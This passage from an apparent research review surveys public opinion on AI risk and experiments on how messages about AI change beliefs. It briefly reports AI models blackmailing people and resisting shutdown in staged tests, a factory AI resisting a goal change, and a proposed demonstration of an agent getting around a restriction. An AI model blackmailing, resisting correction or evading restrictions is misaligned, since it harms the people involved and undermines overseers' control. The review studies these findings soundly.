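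This question doesn't measure what people are concerned about, which could be anything from homework to extinction. More specific questions get very different numbers. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% expect AI to make their personal information less secure. They also found that 63% think AI is advancing too quickly, and only 2% think it is advancing too slowly. But *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), from the polling company Gallup, reports that 27% of workers worry about technology making their own job obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier.

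People also worry more about the risk AI poses to society than the risk to themselves. In the Wisconsin survey, 49% put the risk to society in the top two of five categories, while 24% put the risk to themselves there. A voter who thinks AI will mostly hurt other people has less reason to make it their top issue.

Each month, Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and hardly anyone names AI. It has no category of its own in the *Most Important Problem* results for autumn 2026, and the closest one, "Advancement of computers/technology", is at 1%. Just before the midterm elections, after two months of resignations, incidents and public warnings about AI, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) listed the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as voters' leading priorities.

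### Why many worry and few rank AI first

The pattern extends beyond the United States. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to press for action on AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 31% were confident that AI will benefit humanity. It also cites this survey and others as showing that around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI. Yet people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

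Trippenbach and colleagues think the ranking understates how much AI matters to people. They think most people see AI as one of several things making life less stable, along with insecure work and institutions they don't trust, rather than as a separate problem. Women and people on lower incomes were more concerned about AI than average, which fits this explanation. A ranking makes people choose between AI and unemployment, so someone who fears losing a job to AI may well choose "unemployment" and be counted as not caring about AI.

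The concern may also be shallow. Telling a pollster that something worries you takes less thought than naming a problem unprompted, and most people will agree that losing control of a powerful machine sounds bad. A pollster could partly separate these explanations by asking everyone who chose unemployment what they expect to cause it.

The Seismic Foundation's press release for *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) was more upbeat than the ranking. It announced that "the Public Is Ready to Mobilize" and that the public was "beginning to question" whether AI is a net positive. A single survey can't show a change in opinion, and the claim about mobilising refers only to five groups that the foundation considers closest to taking civic action.

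Trippenbach and colleagues accept the argument that governments pass strong rules on AI only when many voters care, and add that lobbyists and officials mostly decide the outcome when an issue ranks low. If they are right, a campaigner can't treat a finding such as "60% are concerned" as a sign of political pressure. How voters rank AI matters less to an organisation that only wants people to understand it.

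### How wording changes the result

About 60% of people say they are concerned when a pollster asks about losing control of AI, but Trippenbach and colleagues also cite research in which the public considers catastrophic risks from AI unlikely. A reporter could therefore write either that most people fear AI will escape control or that the public dismisses AI doom.

The same person can give both answers. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% would probably call it unlikely but would still have good reason to be concerned. Concern depends on both how likely an event seems and how bad it would be, while a question about likelihood covers only the first. The two questions also describe different events, because people could lose control of an AI system without a catastrophe following. To find out how much of the gap comes from "concerned" and how much from "catastrophe", a pollster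 would have to change one word at a time and assign the versions to respondents at random.

The choice of answers can matter as much as the question. Eom and colleagues asked how risky AI will be for society, and then asked the same about generative AI, which they defined as AI that creates new content. These are the top three answers on each five-point scale, as the appendix prints them:

| | Third-highest answer | Second-highest answer | Highest answer |
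|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Somewhat risky: 37.0% | Mostly risky: 28.7% | Very risky: 19.9% |
| Generative AI | Somewhat risky: 38.7% | Very risky: 22.7% | Extremely risky: 17.6% |

The summary at the front adds up the top two answers in each row and labels both totals "very or extremely risky". By that count, 48.6% of respondents see AI as a serious risk to society and 40.3% see generative AI as one. But the AI total includes people who answered "mostly risky", which is milder than "very risky". Counting only answers of "very risky" or stronger gives 19.9% for AI and 40.3% for generative AI, which reverses the order. Unless the appendix has misprinted a scale, these figures are not a sound basis for comparing the two.

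Surveys about AI also may not show what people think of AGI. Before answering, people in the Wisconsin survey read a description of AI that gave self-driving cars, photo apps that recognise faces, and music recommendations as examples. It also told them that some AI can work "without human supervision" and can replace people in many tasks, which could have made them more worried. About a quarter (26%) then agreed that it is wrong to create AI regardless of the benefits. That figure is poor evidence of opposition to AGI, because the examples people had read were of much more limited AI. A question about machines that can do most intellectual work might get far more agreement, or it might confuse most respondents.

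### Whether people who use AI understand it better

If people learn about AI from working systems, users should know more about it than non-users, and there is some evidence that they do. Agergaard and colleagues summarise a survey of more than 4,000 people in seven countries, carried out in 2023 and 2024. People who used generative AI to look up science knew more about AI than others, were more aware of its limitations, and trusted it more.

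The association mostly vanished when Agergaard and colleagues analysed the Danish sample in more detail. They examined 29 variables, including trust, quiz answers, age, education and experience with four AI tools, and drew a link between two only if they were still associated after accounting for the other 27. For example, if ChatGPT users did better on a quiz only because they tended to be younger, users and non-users of the same age would score equally well, and the method would draw no link between use and knowledge.

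About half the Danes surveyed (48%) had used ChatGPT, but no measure of experience was linked to trust, knowledge, exposure to science news or any personal characteristic. Experience may still teach people something, since the method can miss weak links with only 514 people. Having used a chatbot is also a crude measure of experience, because it doesn't show what someone used it for or how carefully they checked the answers.

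The Danish analysis linked trust in generative AI to both a mistaken belief and a correct one. People who considered generative AI reliable were more likely to believe, wrongly, that it relies only on trustworthy sources. Those who felt that it welcomes their participation were more likely to know that it takes the earlier conversation into account. A pleasant chat might teach someone that it does this while also encouraging the mistaken belief about its sources, though the survey can't show that this happened.

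In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Tully, Longoni and Appel found that people who know less about AI tend to be more open to using it, apparently because it seems more magical to them. This counts against the hope that explaining AI to people will make them warm to it. It doesn't necessarily contradict the seven-country survey, because being open to AI in general is different from using it to look up science.

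Whether people who use AI more also like it more depends on which groups are compared. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on more than 10,000 Americans polled between April and August 2025, reports that the most frequent users have highly positive opinions of AI. They are a small group, and among Americans as a whole, 49% expected AI to affect the world negatively and only 18% positively. But when Gottfried and colleagues compared age groups, they found that adults under 30 stand out for how much they use AI, yet are more likely than older people to expect it to harm both society and themselves. Both findings can be true, because a generation can contain most of the enthusiasts and also many people who use chatbots for work or study and resent it.

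None of these surveys can show that using AI changes what people know or feel. It is at least as plausible that what people know or feel affects whether they use AI, and there is some direct evidence for this. Gottfried and colleagues asked 2,502 people who don't use chatbots why they don't. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, concern about personal information for 54%, and distrust of the answers for 45%. These opinions keep people away from chatbots, so users would think better of AI than non-users even if using it never changed anyone's mind. A person's job or education could also affect both whether they use AI and what they know or feel about it. A fair test would give randomly chosen non-users a chatbot for several months and then compare them with non-users still waiting for one.

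Using AI probably does teach people about errors such as hallucination. In the Wisconsin survey, 53% said AI had given them a wrong answer that sounded real. But people learn little from such mistakes about losing control of a stronger system.

Knowledge may not drive opinion. *Ingredients of “a confusing cocktail”* compares four explanations for 981 American adults' opinions of AI: trust, ways of coping with a perceived threat from AI, media use, and knowledge. Trust predicted their opinions best, followed by coping. This is another correlation, but it fits poorly with the deficit model, which implies that knowledge should be the best predictor.

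### News, films and beliefs about AGI

According to *cultivation theory*, which researchers first developed to study television, people who spend a lot of time with a medium gradually come to see the world as that medium portrays it. *First-order* effects are changes in people's estimates of fact, such as how common violent crime is, and *second-order* effects are changes in their attitudes and feelings, such as whether strangers seem dangerous.

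Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied this theory to AGI in *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence*. They examined how exposure to AI in news and entertainment is related to people's numerical estimates of AI's development, and treated emotional responses separately. They describe the cognitive and emotional pathways as "diverging", meaning that news and entertainment relate differently to beliefs than to feelings. If so, a person's forecast for AGI and their fear of it may have partly separate origins, and an explainer that corrects the forecast could leave the fear unchanged.

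People choose what they watch and read, so this kind of association can't show how the media affected them. Someone who already expects AGI soon will click on more articles about it, and someone who finds robots thrilling will see more films about them. The findings on science fiction are also mixed, since researchers have linked watching it both to reservations about robots and to support for AI.

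Americans' choice of news outlets seems to make little difference to their view of AI researchers. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) used people's political ideology and the outlets they followed to predict how favourably they saw different kinds of scientist. Together these accounted for 49% of the variation in views of climate scientists and 38% for scientists in general, but only 7% for AI scientists in 2025. The media could still influence views of AI scientists. If Fox News and its rivals cover AI similarly, their audiences will end up with similar views, and comparing those audiences won't show the effect of the coverage.

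### Whom the public believes

Walter and colleagues ran their surveys for the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which, as noted earlier, found that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than other scientists. The surveys asked for agreement with 13 statements on a scale from 1 to 5. About 1,500 people rated climate scientists in November 2023, and about 1,700 rated AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2025. In these selected averages, a higher score is always more favourable:

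| Judgement | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Don't cut corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |

Walter and colleagues conclude that fear of unintended consequences drives the difference. AI scientists do get their worst score on this measure, but scientists in general also score fairly badly on it. The gap between the two groups is 0.52 points for both unintended consequences and shared values, and 0.59 for trustworthiness. The public's doubts are therefore broader than the study's abstract suggests. People think AI scientists are reasonably competent and not especially sloppy, but don't trust them much or feel that AI scientists share their values.

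AI scientists' reputation scores hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, although more Americans were using AI in 2025.

Trust in AI scientists was not very partisan. On the same five-point scale, liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did in 2025, compared with a gap of 1.32 points for climate scientists in 2023. Eom and colleagues also found that Democrats and Republicans saw similar risks to society from AI. Views of companies and government may be becoming more partisan. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly. Gottfried and colleagues found no meaningful gap between the parties on that question in 2024. Confidence that the government will regulate AI effectively was even lower, with 67% of all adults having little or none.

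Most people would still like scientists to explain things to them. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Public Engagement With Scientists* (Mackey, Villanueva and colleagues, 2026), the Wisconsin team asked 7,066 Americans about science events such as festivals and talks. The respondents included the people in the team's AI survey and others it had surveyed about gene editing and lab-grown brain tissue. Most (89%) wanted such events to teach them how science works, and 78% wanted a chance to express ethical and societal concerns. Far fewer (38%) wanted to tell scientists that some areas of research should be off-limits.

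These answers partly support both sides of the argument over explanation and dialogue. People want the facts, as the deficit model assumes, but they also want someone to listen, and only 31% thought that scientists enjoy interacting with the public. A slight majority (51%) wanted events to give the public a say in stopping research that crosses moral boundaries. That is a larger role than the AI researchers surveyed by University College London had in mind when they preferred to consult the public "downstream".

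## What controlled tests of messages show

Most people say they want scientists to explain things to them, but a survey can't show how an explanation would affect their beliefs. To learn that, researchers have to give different people different messages and then compare their answers.

### Why random assignment matters

Researchers can test whether a warning that AI could cause human extinction makes people more worried by choosing at random who reads it. If people choose for themselves, the readers will probably end up more worried than the rest, but they may have been more worried to begin with. Random assignment should give the two groups roughly the same mix of ages, politics, fears and experience with chatbots. The groups will still differ a little by luck, but statisticians can work out how large a difference luck is likely to produce. If the groups differ by much more than that after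 one of them reads the warning, the warning is almost certainly the reason. Studies such as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk, have no second group for comparison.

Most experiments on AI messages question participants right after they read the text, so they can't show whether an effect lasts until the following week. They can also miss effects that build up over years of headlines. Participants are usually paid to read to the end, unlike news readers, and nobody is there to argue with the text. Some participants may also guess what the researchers are looking for and answer accordingly.

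### Human-like wording and frightening content

Many critics of AI journalism object to phrases such as "the model thinks". In an experiment, Hou and colleagues found that such phrases made little immediate difference. They also tested the effect of changing the content.

Between January and May 2026, the researchers collected responses from 900 Americans without a computer science background, who each received $16.50 to read seven or eight pages about AI. Two packets explained language models, and two explained recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or purchases. The packets in each pair differed only in wording. For example, one said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth packet, which the researchers called Doomsday, warned of catastrophe,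 using excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's study of blackmail by AI models.

Participants took a short quiz after each article, and the researchers dropped anyone with fewer than seven correct answers out of nine, which left 815 people. Before and after reading, participants answered questions that gave thirteen measures, including who is responsible when AI does harm and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. These are the average changes on three of the measures, each with a five-point scale:

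| Measure | Language models, human-like wording | Language models, neutral wording | Recommendations, human-like wording | Recommendations, neutral wording | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.40 |
| Testing can make AI safe | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.16 | +0.13 | −0.32 |
| People could lose control of AI | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.14 |

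Scores for human-like and neutral wording differ by at most 0.12 points here. Hou and colleagues judged such differences with *Bayes factors*, which compare how likely the results are under two hypotheses, in this case that the wording had no effect and that it had some effect. With the two technologies combined, the results for "AI is good for society" were 8.2 times as likely if the wording had no effect.

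The odds that wording makes no difference also depend on what someone believed beforehand, so this result doesn't by itself put them at 8.2 to 1. A reader who started at even odds should now be about 89% confident that there is no effect. A critic who had thought an effect four times as likely as none should now think it about half as likely as none.

An ordinary significance test can't show that there is no effect, because a nonsignificant result may also mean that the study was too small to detect one. Hou and colleagues treat a Bayes factor above 3 as moderate evidence for one hypothesis over the other, above 10 as strong evidence, and below 3 in either direction as inconclusive. They found moderate evidence of no effect on twelve of the thirteen measures, with factors from 3.8 to 9.2. The result for the other measure, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive.

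The factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers expected. Hou and colleagues assumed that a real effect on a five-point scale would typically be half a point or smaller. For the language-model packets, the factor for faith in safety testing was 3.1 in favour of no effect. When the researchers assumed effects half as large, the factor fell to 1.7, which is inconclusive. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that wording doesn't have a large immediate effect, but weak evidence about small ones. A small effect could still matter to someone who reads "AI thinks" every day for years.

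The warning changed people's answers. Hou and colleagues compared the answers its 97 readers gave before and after reading it, and got a Bayes factor of about 147,000 for a change in their view of AI's effect on society and 37 for a change in their faith in testing. That comparison alone would have the same weakness as the Harvard study, but the researchers had assigned all five packets at random, so the other readers can serve as a comparison group. On both measures, the warning's readers moved about half a point further toward pessimism than the other readers did.

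Agreement with statements about losing control of AI fell in every group, even among people who had read a warning of catastrophe, probably because the questions changed. Before reading, people judged mild statements, such as that AI can influence opinions. Afterwards they judged stronger ones, such as that people may be unable to turn off a sufficiently advanced AI. Hou and colleagues compared answers from before and after the reading and called the warning's effect inconclusive. But every group got the same questions, and agreement fell least among the people who had read the warning, so they were probably more willing than the others to believe that humans could lose control.

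By the same comparison, a neutral explanation of language models also seems to have had some of this effect, since its readers' agreement fell much less than that of people who read about recommendation systems. One article in the language-model packets described how little researchers understand about why these models work, and one of the later statements was that AI may act in ways nobody fully understands. An ordinary explainer may therefore raise concern about control without mentioning catastrophe. This still needs a proper test, because Hou and colleagues didn't set out to study it and more people failed the quiz in the language-model groups, which makes the groups less comparable.

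The evidence favoured the warning having no effect on whom people held responsible for harm or whether they expected AI to replace human workers, which suggests that they responded to the content of the articles rather than becoming gloomier about everything. They also described a chatbot in slightly more human terms afterwards. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor they report is 2.7, which is inconclusive by their own standard.

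### Extinction headlines and present harms

If a warning can change people's minds in one sitting, it might also displace their other worries, as Lennard and other critics of the laboratories fear. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants in the first and third experiments were American, while half of those in the second were American and half were British.

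The researchers randomly assigned people to see either no headlines or five headlines with short opening texts on one topic: extinction, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. They had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the content, but not the tone, would differ between groups. People then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

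This is how extinction headlines changed the ratings, compared with seeing no headlines:

| Rating | First experiment (3,000 people) | Second experiment (3,000 people) | Third experiment (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI can cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12, could be chance |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, could be chance |
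| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36, could be chance | +0.07, could be chance |

Extinction headlines made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, though the evidence was weaker in the third experiment, which used a ten-point scale for the same question. The headlines mostly didn't reduce people's concern about present harms. If anything, they made people slightly more likely to think that AI could cause those harms too, perhaps because one kind of bad news about a technology makes other kinds easier to believe.

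The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had listed 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments. Even if headlines had no effect, three or four of those would pass the usual significance test by chance, so the researchers adjusted their results for this. After the adjustment, the drop had a p-value of 0.051, narrowly missing the 0.05 threshold. A reporter who knew only about the second experiment might have written that extinction stories make people take present harms less seriously.

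The larger third experiment found a small rise instead. With a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, the result is compatible with a drop of at most about 0.2 on a ten-point scale. That is good evidence against a large distraction effect, though the title's unqualified "do not distract" is slightly stronger than the data support.

Every group, including the people who had just seen extinction headlines, rated AI as much less capable of causing a catastrophe than of causing present harms, and rated a catastrophe as much less likely. People thought a catastrophe, if it happened, would have about as much impact as the present harms. That rating is hard to take literally because one of the outcomes is human extinction, and people may have just been marking both as serious.

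Distraction could still happen in newspapers and parliaments, which these experiments didn't test. A person can worry about two risks at once, but front-page space and parliamentary time are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly argues that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, regulation and institutions' priorities. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the risks by impact or likelihood, but the results above come from separate ratings, which don't require participants to put one risk ahead of another.

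### Which messages people say would make them act

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues had 1,063 Americans choose between messages to find out which ones would best move them to act, for example by contacting a politician or signing a petition. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

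The study used *best-worst scaling*. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random from the 18, and picked the most and the least compelling. Each person therefore saw each message just over three times on average.

The simplest way to score such a test is to take the number of times people chose a message as best, subtract the number of times they chose it as worst, and divide by the number of times it appeared. Suppose ten people see the same four messages once:

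| Message about | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | (5 − 1) ÷ 10 = +0.4 |
| Children | 3 | 0 | (3 − 0) ÷ 10 = +0.3 |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | (1 − 3) ÷ 10 = −0.2 |
| Extinction | 1 | 6 | (1 − 6) ÷ 10 = −0.5 |

The method is good at separating messages that people would all rate "very important" if they could. But the scores always add up to zero, so they measure only how strong the messages are relative to each other. The table would look the same whether all ten people would sign a petition after reading any of the four messages or none of them would. A score of −0.5 doesn't mean that the message put people off. One person in the example found extinction the most compelling, and an organisation looking for a few committed recruits might care more about that person than about the average.

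In the real test, messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children also did well and differed least from one another. Messages about weapons did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last. According to the abstract, existential risk was the lowest theme "across all demographics", but in the paper's results it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

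Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. One mental-health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's score, which would otherwise have been about zero. A better-written message about extinction might have raised that theme's score by a similar amount, though it would have needed a large increase to do well.

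### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why messages about extinction fail. The first comes from *terror management theory*, which holds that people reminded of death defend themselves by avoiding or dismissing the message. The second is *exponential growth bias*, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling, which makes a rapid takeoff in AI seem unrealistic. The third is the *self-reference effect*. People engage with and remember information better when they can connect it with their own lives, which is hard to do with an AI takeover because nobody has lived through one.

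The researchers admit that their use of these theories is "inferential", since nobody had tested them directly on messages about AI risk. Some of the evidence fits badly with terror management. The extinction headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments made people more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, so people didn't dismiss them. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people talking about children kept returning to teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, so death evidently doesn't stop people from engaging with a subject.

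Exponential growth bias could well make people doubt that AI will improve quickly. But someone can believe that superintelligence is dangerous without any view about how soon it will arrive, so the bias explains only part of the resistance. Researchers could test the bias's effect by showing half of the participants how repeated doubling works before they read a forecast.

Self-reference is a better explanation, because jobs and children are close to most people's lives. But people over 65 were among the most responsive to messages about jobs, and people without children ranked children second. Both groups may have been thinking of relatives, or may just have cared about other people.

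A simpler explanation is that people may prefer to sign the petition about jobs because they think AI will probably take jobs and probably won't kill everyone. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people rated a catastrophe as less likely than present harms. If so, organisations that want people to act on existential risk need to give them better reasons to think it likely, and choosing a more relatable theme won't do that.

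The test also measured what people said would move them, which may differ from what actually moves them. Trippenbach and colleagues noticed this problem in their focus groups, where people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own employment with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A stronger test would show each person one message and then count how many people email a politician.

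Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper recommends a campaign based on everyday harms. The researchers hope that rules people demand to protect jobs and children, such as safety testing before release, will later help prevent catastrophe, though they concede that the campaign might get no further than age limits for chatbots. Their interest doesn't invalidate the ranking, which can't have entirely pleased them, since they worry about existential risk themselves. But they asked which message is most useful to a campaign, and didn't test whether participants understood what AI might do to jobs or how people could lose control of it.

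### Two ways to simplify

An explainer with little space often falls back on the authority of scientists or leaves out the qualifications. Researchers have tested both.

In *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), researchers at three American universities ran two experiments with messages about scientific agreement on AI. They tested the *gateway belief model*, the idea that learning that scientists agree changes people's own beliefs, which then increases their support for action. The messages indirectly increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness. They led people to think that more scientists agreed, and this perception was associated with more favourable beliefs and more hope.

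The researchers randomly assigned who saw the message but not who felt hopeful, so hope might result from support for AI research instead of causing it. In experiments on climate change, such messages have corrected people's estimates of the scientific consensus far more than they have changed people's worry or support for action.

Surveys show that scientists disagree about AGI, which is a harder problem for anyone explaining it. It would be honest to tell the public that most surveyed experts think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but not that most expect a catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement may still have worked as a consensus message, because a long list of famous signatories suggests agreement even when the text they signed contains no claim of it.

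The other shortcut is the *generic*, a statement about a whole category without a qualifier such as "some" or "most", as in "statins reduce cardiovascular events". In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees to rate 18 findings from psychology and medicine. Each finding was randomly worded as a generic, a past-tense statement ("statins reduced") or a hedged statement ("might" or "the study suggests"). Participants used five-point scales to rate how widely the finding applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it.

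Findings seemed to apply less widely when they were stated in the past tense (by 0.36 points) or hedged (by 0.30) than when they were stated as generics. Compared with generics, credibility was 0.05 points higher for the past tense and 0.14 lower for hedges. Psychologists also read the generics more narrowly than laypeople did, by about a third of a point, and medical researchers did so by about half a point. A researcher who writes "AI models resist being shut down" may mean that some models did so in a test, while a lay reader takes it to be true of AI in general.

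The simplest way to discourage readers from overgeneralizing a finding is to report it in the past tense. "In a staged test, Claude threatened to expose an invented engineer's affair" is hardly longer than "AI models blackmail people", and readers should find it no less credible. But the past tense works less well on laypeople, who most need it. It lowered psychologists' ratings of how widely a finding applied by almost half a point more than laypeople's. An explainer for the general public probably also needs to state a limit plainly, such as "this has not happened outside tests", if that is still true.

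Hedges may be better than their ratings indicate. When Peters and colleagues asked people directly which wording would best report a typical finding, 64% chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the generic. Many disliked "might", which one person said "doesn't need any study at all". The researchers had grouped "might" with "suggests", which may partly explain why hedges were rated poorly.

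The researchers asked two chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, the same questions. Both rated the findings as more credible and more widely applicable than laypeople did, and ChatGPT-5 preferred the generic wording 52% of the time because it was clear and confident. Newer models may behave differently, but if they don't, someone who asks a chatbot to simplify a careful system card could get the kind of sentence that most people in the study considered overconfident.

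The findings in this experiment weren't about AI, and the experiment didn't test whether readers correctly judged how widely a finding applied. The results show that wording changes how widely people think a claim applies, but they don't show whether people understand the claim.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Hoes and Gilardi measured whether extinction messages change people's beliefs about AI's risks, while Trippenbach and colleagues measured which messages people consider better reasons to sign a petition. An organisation could therefore cite the first study to argue that extinction messages work and the second to argue that they fail, but both results can hold for the same person. Suppose someone rates AI's ability to cause a catastrophe at 2.5 out of 5 and its ability to destroy jobs at 3.5. If an extinction headline raises the first rating to 2.75, the person will still pick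 the message about jobs as the better reason to sign.

Concern about AI in general seems easier to change than how people rank its risks. Seven or eight pages of warnings moved people's view of AI's effect on society by about half a point, but even people who had just seen headlines about extinction still ranked present harms above catastrophe. None of these results show whether a message makes people rank AI higher among national problems.

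Researchers have tested understanding less than any other outcome. The closest thing to a test of it is the quiz in Hou and colleagues' experiment. Of the 100 people assigned to the warning packet, 97 passed the quiz, which included questions about what "goal drift" means and how an AI might seek power. So people with no training in computer science can follow a text about these ideas, at least when they are paid to read it. But the quiz was multiple choice, some of the wrong answers were implausible, and nobody took it before reading, so it can't show how much they learned. Someone could also remember that goal drift means a gradual change in an AI's objectives without being able to explain why that would be dangerous.

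The evidence supports using messages about jobs or children to get people to sign a petition, and describing the danger directly to change what they believe about it. It is unknown which approach leaves people better able to judge a new claim about AI.

### Experiments with working systems

All of these tests used text. If people learn about AI mainly from working systems, the most useful experiment would let some participants see or use one and then ask what they think about advanced AI. Such experiments are hard to find, though a few studies include parts of this design.

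*DeliberationBench* (2026) tested whether discussing policy proposals with a chatbot changes people's views in the way that organised public deliberation does. Participants sent between two and ten messages to a randomly assigned chatbot. Six of the twelve topics were about how people and chatbots interact, and the researchers included a control condition partly because merely talking to a chatbot might teach people something about AI. They were studying views on policy proposals, not on AGI.

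Participants in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also talked to a working model and answered questions about their general trust in AI before and after. But all of them had the conversation, and the researchers randomly assigned only whether they saw a warning about it first. The conversation was also meant to change people's minds, so any change in trust could have come from the attempt to persuade them rather than from using AI. *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) compares an interactive picture of the uses of facial recognition with a more conventional dashboard, so it tests ways of explaining the technology rather than the technology itself.

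*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) has the most useful design to copy. Its researchers randomly assigned some people to a conversation with a model and others to a fixed message that a model had written, both about the same political issue. Replacing the political issue with the question of how people could lose control of AI would show whether a conversation teaches more than a page of text. A further step would be to let people watch an AI agent at work. A trial could assign people who rarely use AI to one of five groups, each for half an hour:

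| Group | What people do |
|---|---|
| Explanation | Read a plain account of how people could lose control of an AI system |
| Demonstration | Give tasks to an AI agent and watch it get around a restriction in a staged setting |
| Both | Read a shorter account and watch a shorter demonstration |
| Everyday use | Use a chatbot for recipes and emails |
| Comparison | Read about an unrelated subject |

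The researchers would first test understanding with a new problem. For example, they could ask people who had read about the factory AI that resisted a switch from green cars to red ones to predict what an AI that schedules hospital appointments will do when the hospital changes the AI's goal, and to explain why. The researchers would then ask how likely a loss of control is, how worried people are, and where AI ranks among the country's problems. They would also offer everyone a chance to email a politician and record who does. They would repeat the questions after one month and after six.

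If a good explanation is enough, the explanation group should understand the problem as well as the group that got both the explanation and the demonstration. If people need to see a system, the demonstration group should do better than the explanation group. If ordinary products teach people about control, everyday users should do better than the comparison group.

A trial like this wouldn't be very expensive. By a common rule of thumb, researchers need about 400 people per group to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which most would call small. If a third of the participants drop out before the last survey, they would need to start with 600 per group, or 3,000 in all. At the $16.50 that Hou and colleagues paid, participant fees for the first session would be about $50,000. By the same rule, Severin Field's small test of warnings on AI experts could reliably have detected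 only a very large difference, of about 0.85 standard deviations.

The hardest part would be choosing a demonstration that, unlike the robot Sophia, doesn't make people overestimate the machine. Researchers running the trial should therefore use several demonstrations, including some in which the agent fails at something easy, and ask people afterwards what they think the agent can't do.

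## What changed after talks, campaigns, product releases and incidents

Organisations that address the public about AI rarely run experiments. If they measure anything, they usually ask people the same questions before and after an event and report the difference. One advantage over an experiment is that people chose to attend the talk or buy the book. But other events in the same months, such as a new model or a round of layoffs, may explain the difference, and what persuades people who choose to hear about extinction risk from AI may not persuade anyone else.

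Some studies don't measure people's concern before the intervention. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave 100 people one of four short texts about AI risk and then asked whether reading it had changed how concerned they were. Of these, 79% said they were more concerned. But three of the five possible answers were degrees of "more concerned" and only one was "less concerned", and 20 of the participants were Wilson's friends and family. Participants also had to remember what they had thought a few minutes earlier, and anyone who chose "no change" was in effect telling the researcher that the text had failed.

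### A talk at Harvard

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then had a longer conversation with Greg Kestin, who works on science education at Harvard and had collected objections beforehand. One objection was that language models learn from human writing, so they might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience then asked questions. Kestin and Soares report the audience's views before and after the event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

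The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carry on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The median rose more than the mean because people answered in ranges. Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so no answer could count as anything between 50% and 70%. The median is the middle person's answer, so in an audience like this it either stays the same or jumps by a whole range. Suppose five people answer 12.5%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 87.5%, which makes the median and the mean both 50%. If only the middle person moves up one range, the median jumps to 70% but the mean rises to just 54%. In the real audience,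 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Stayed the same | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 |
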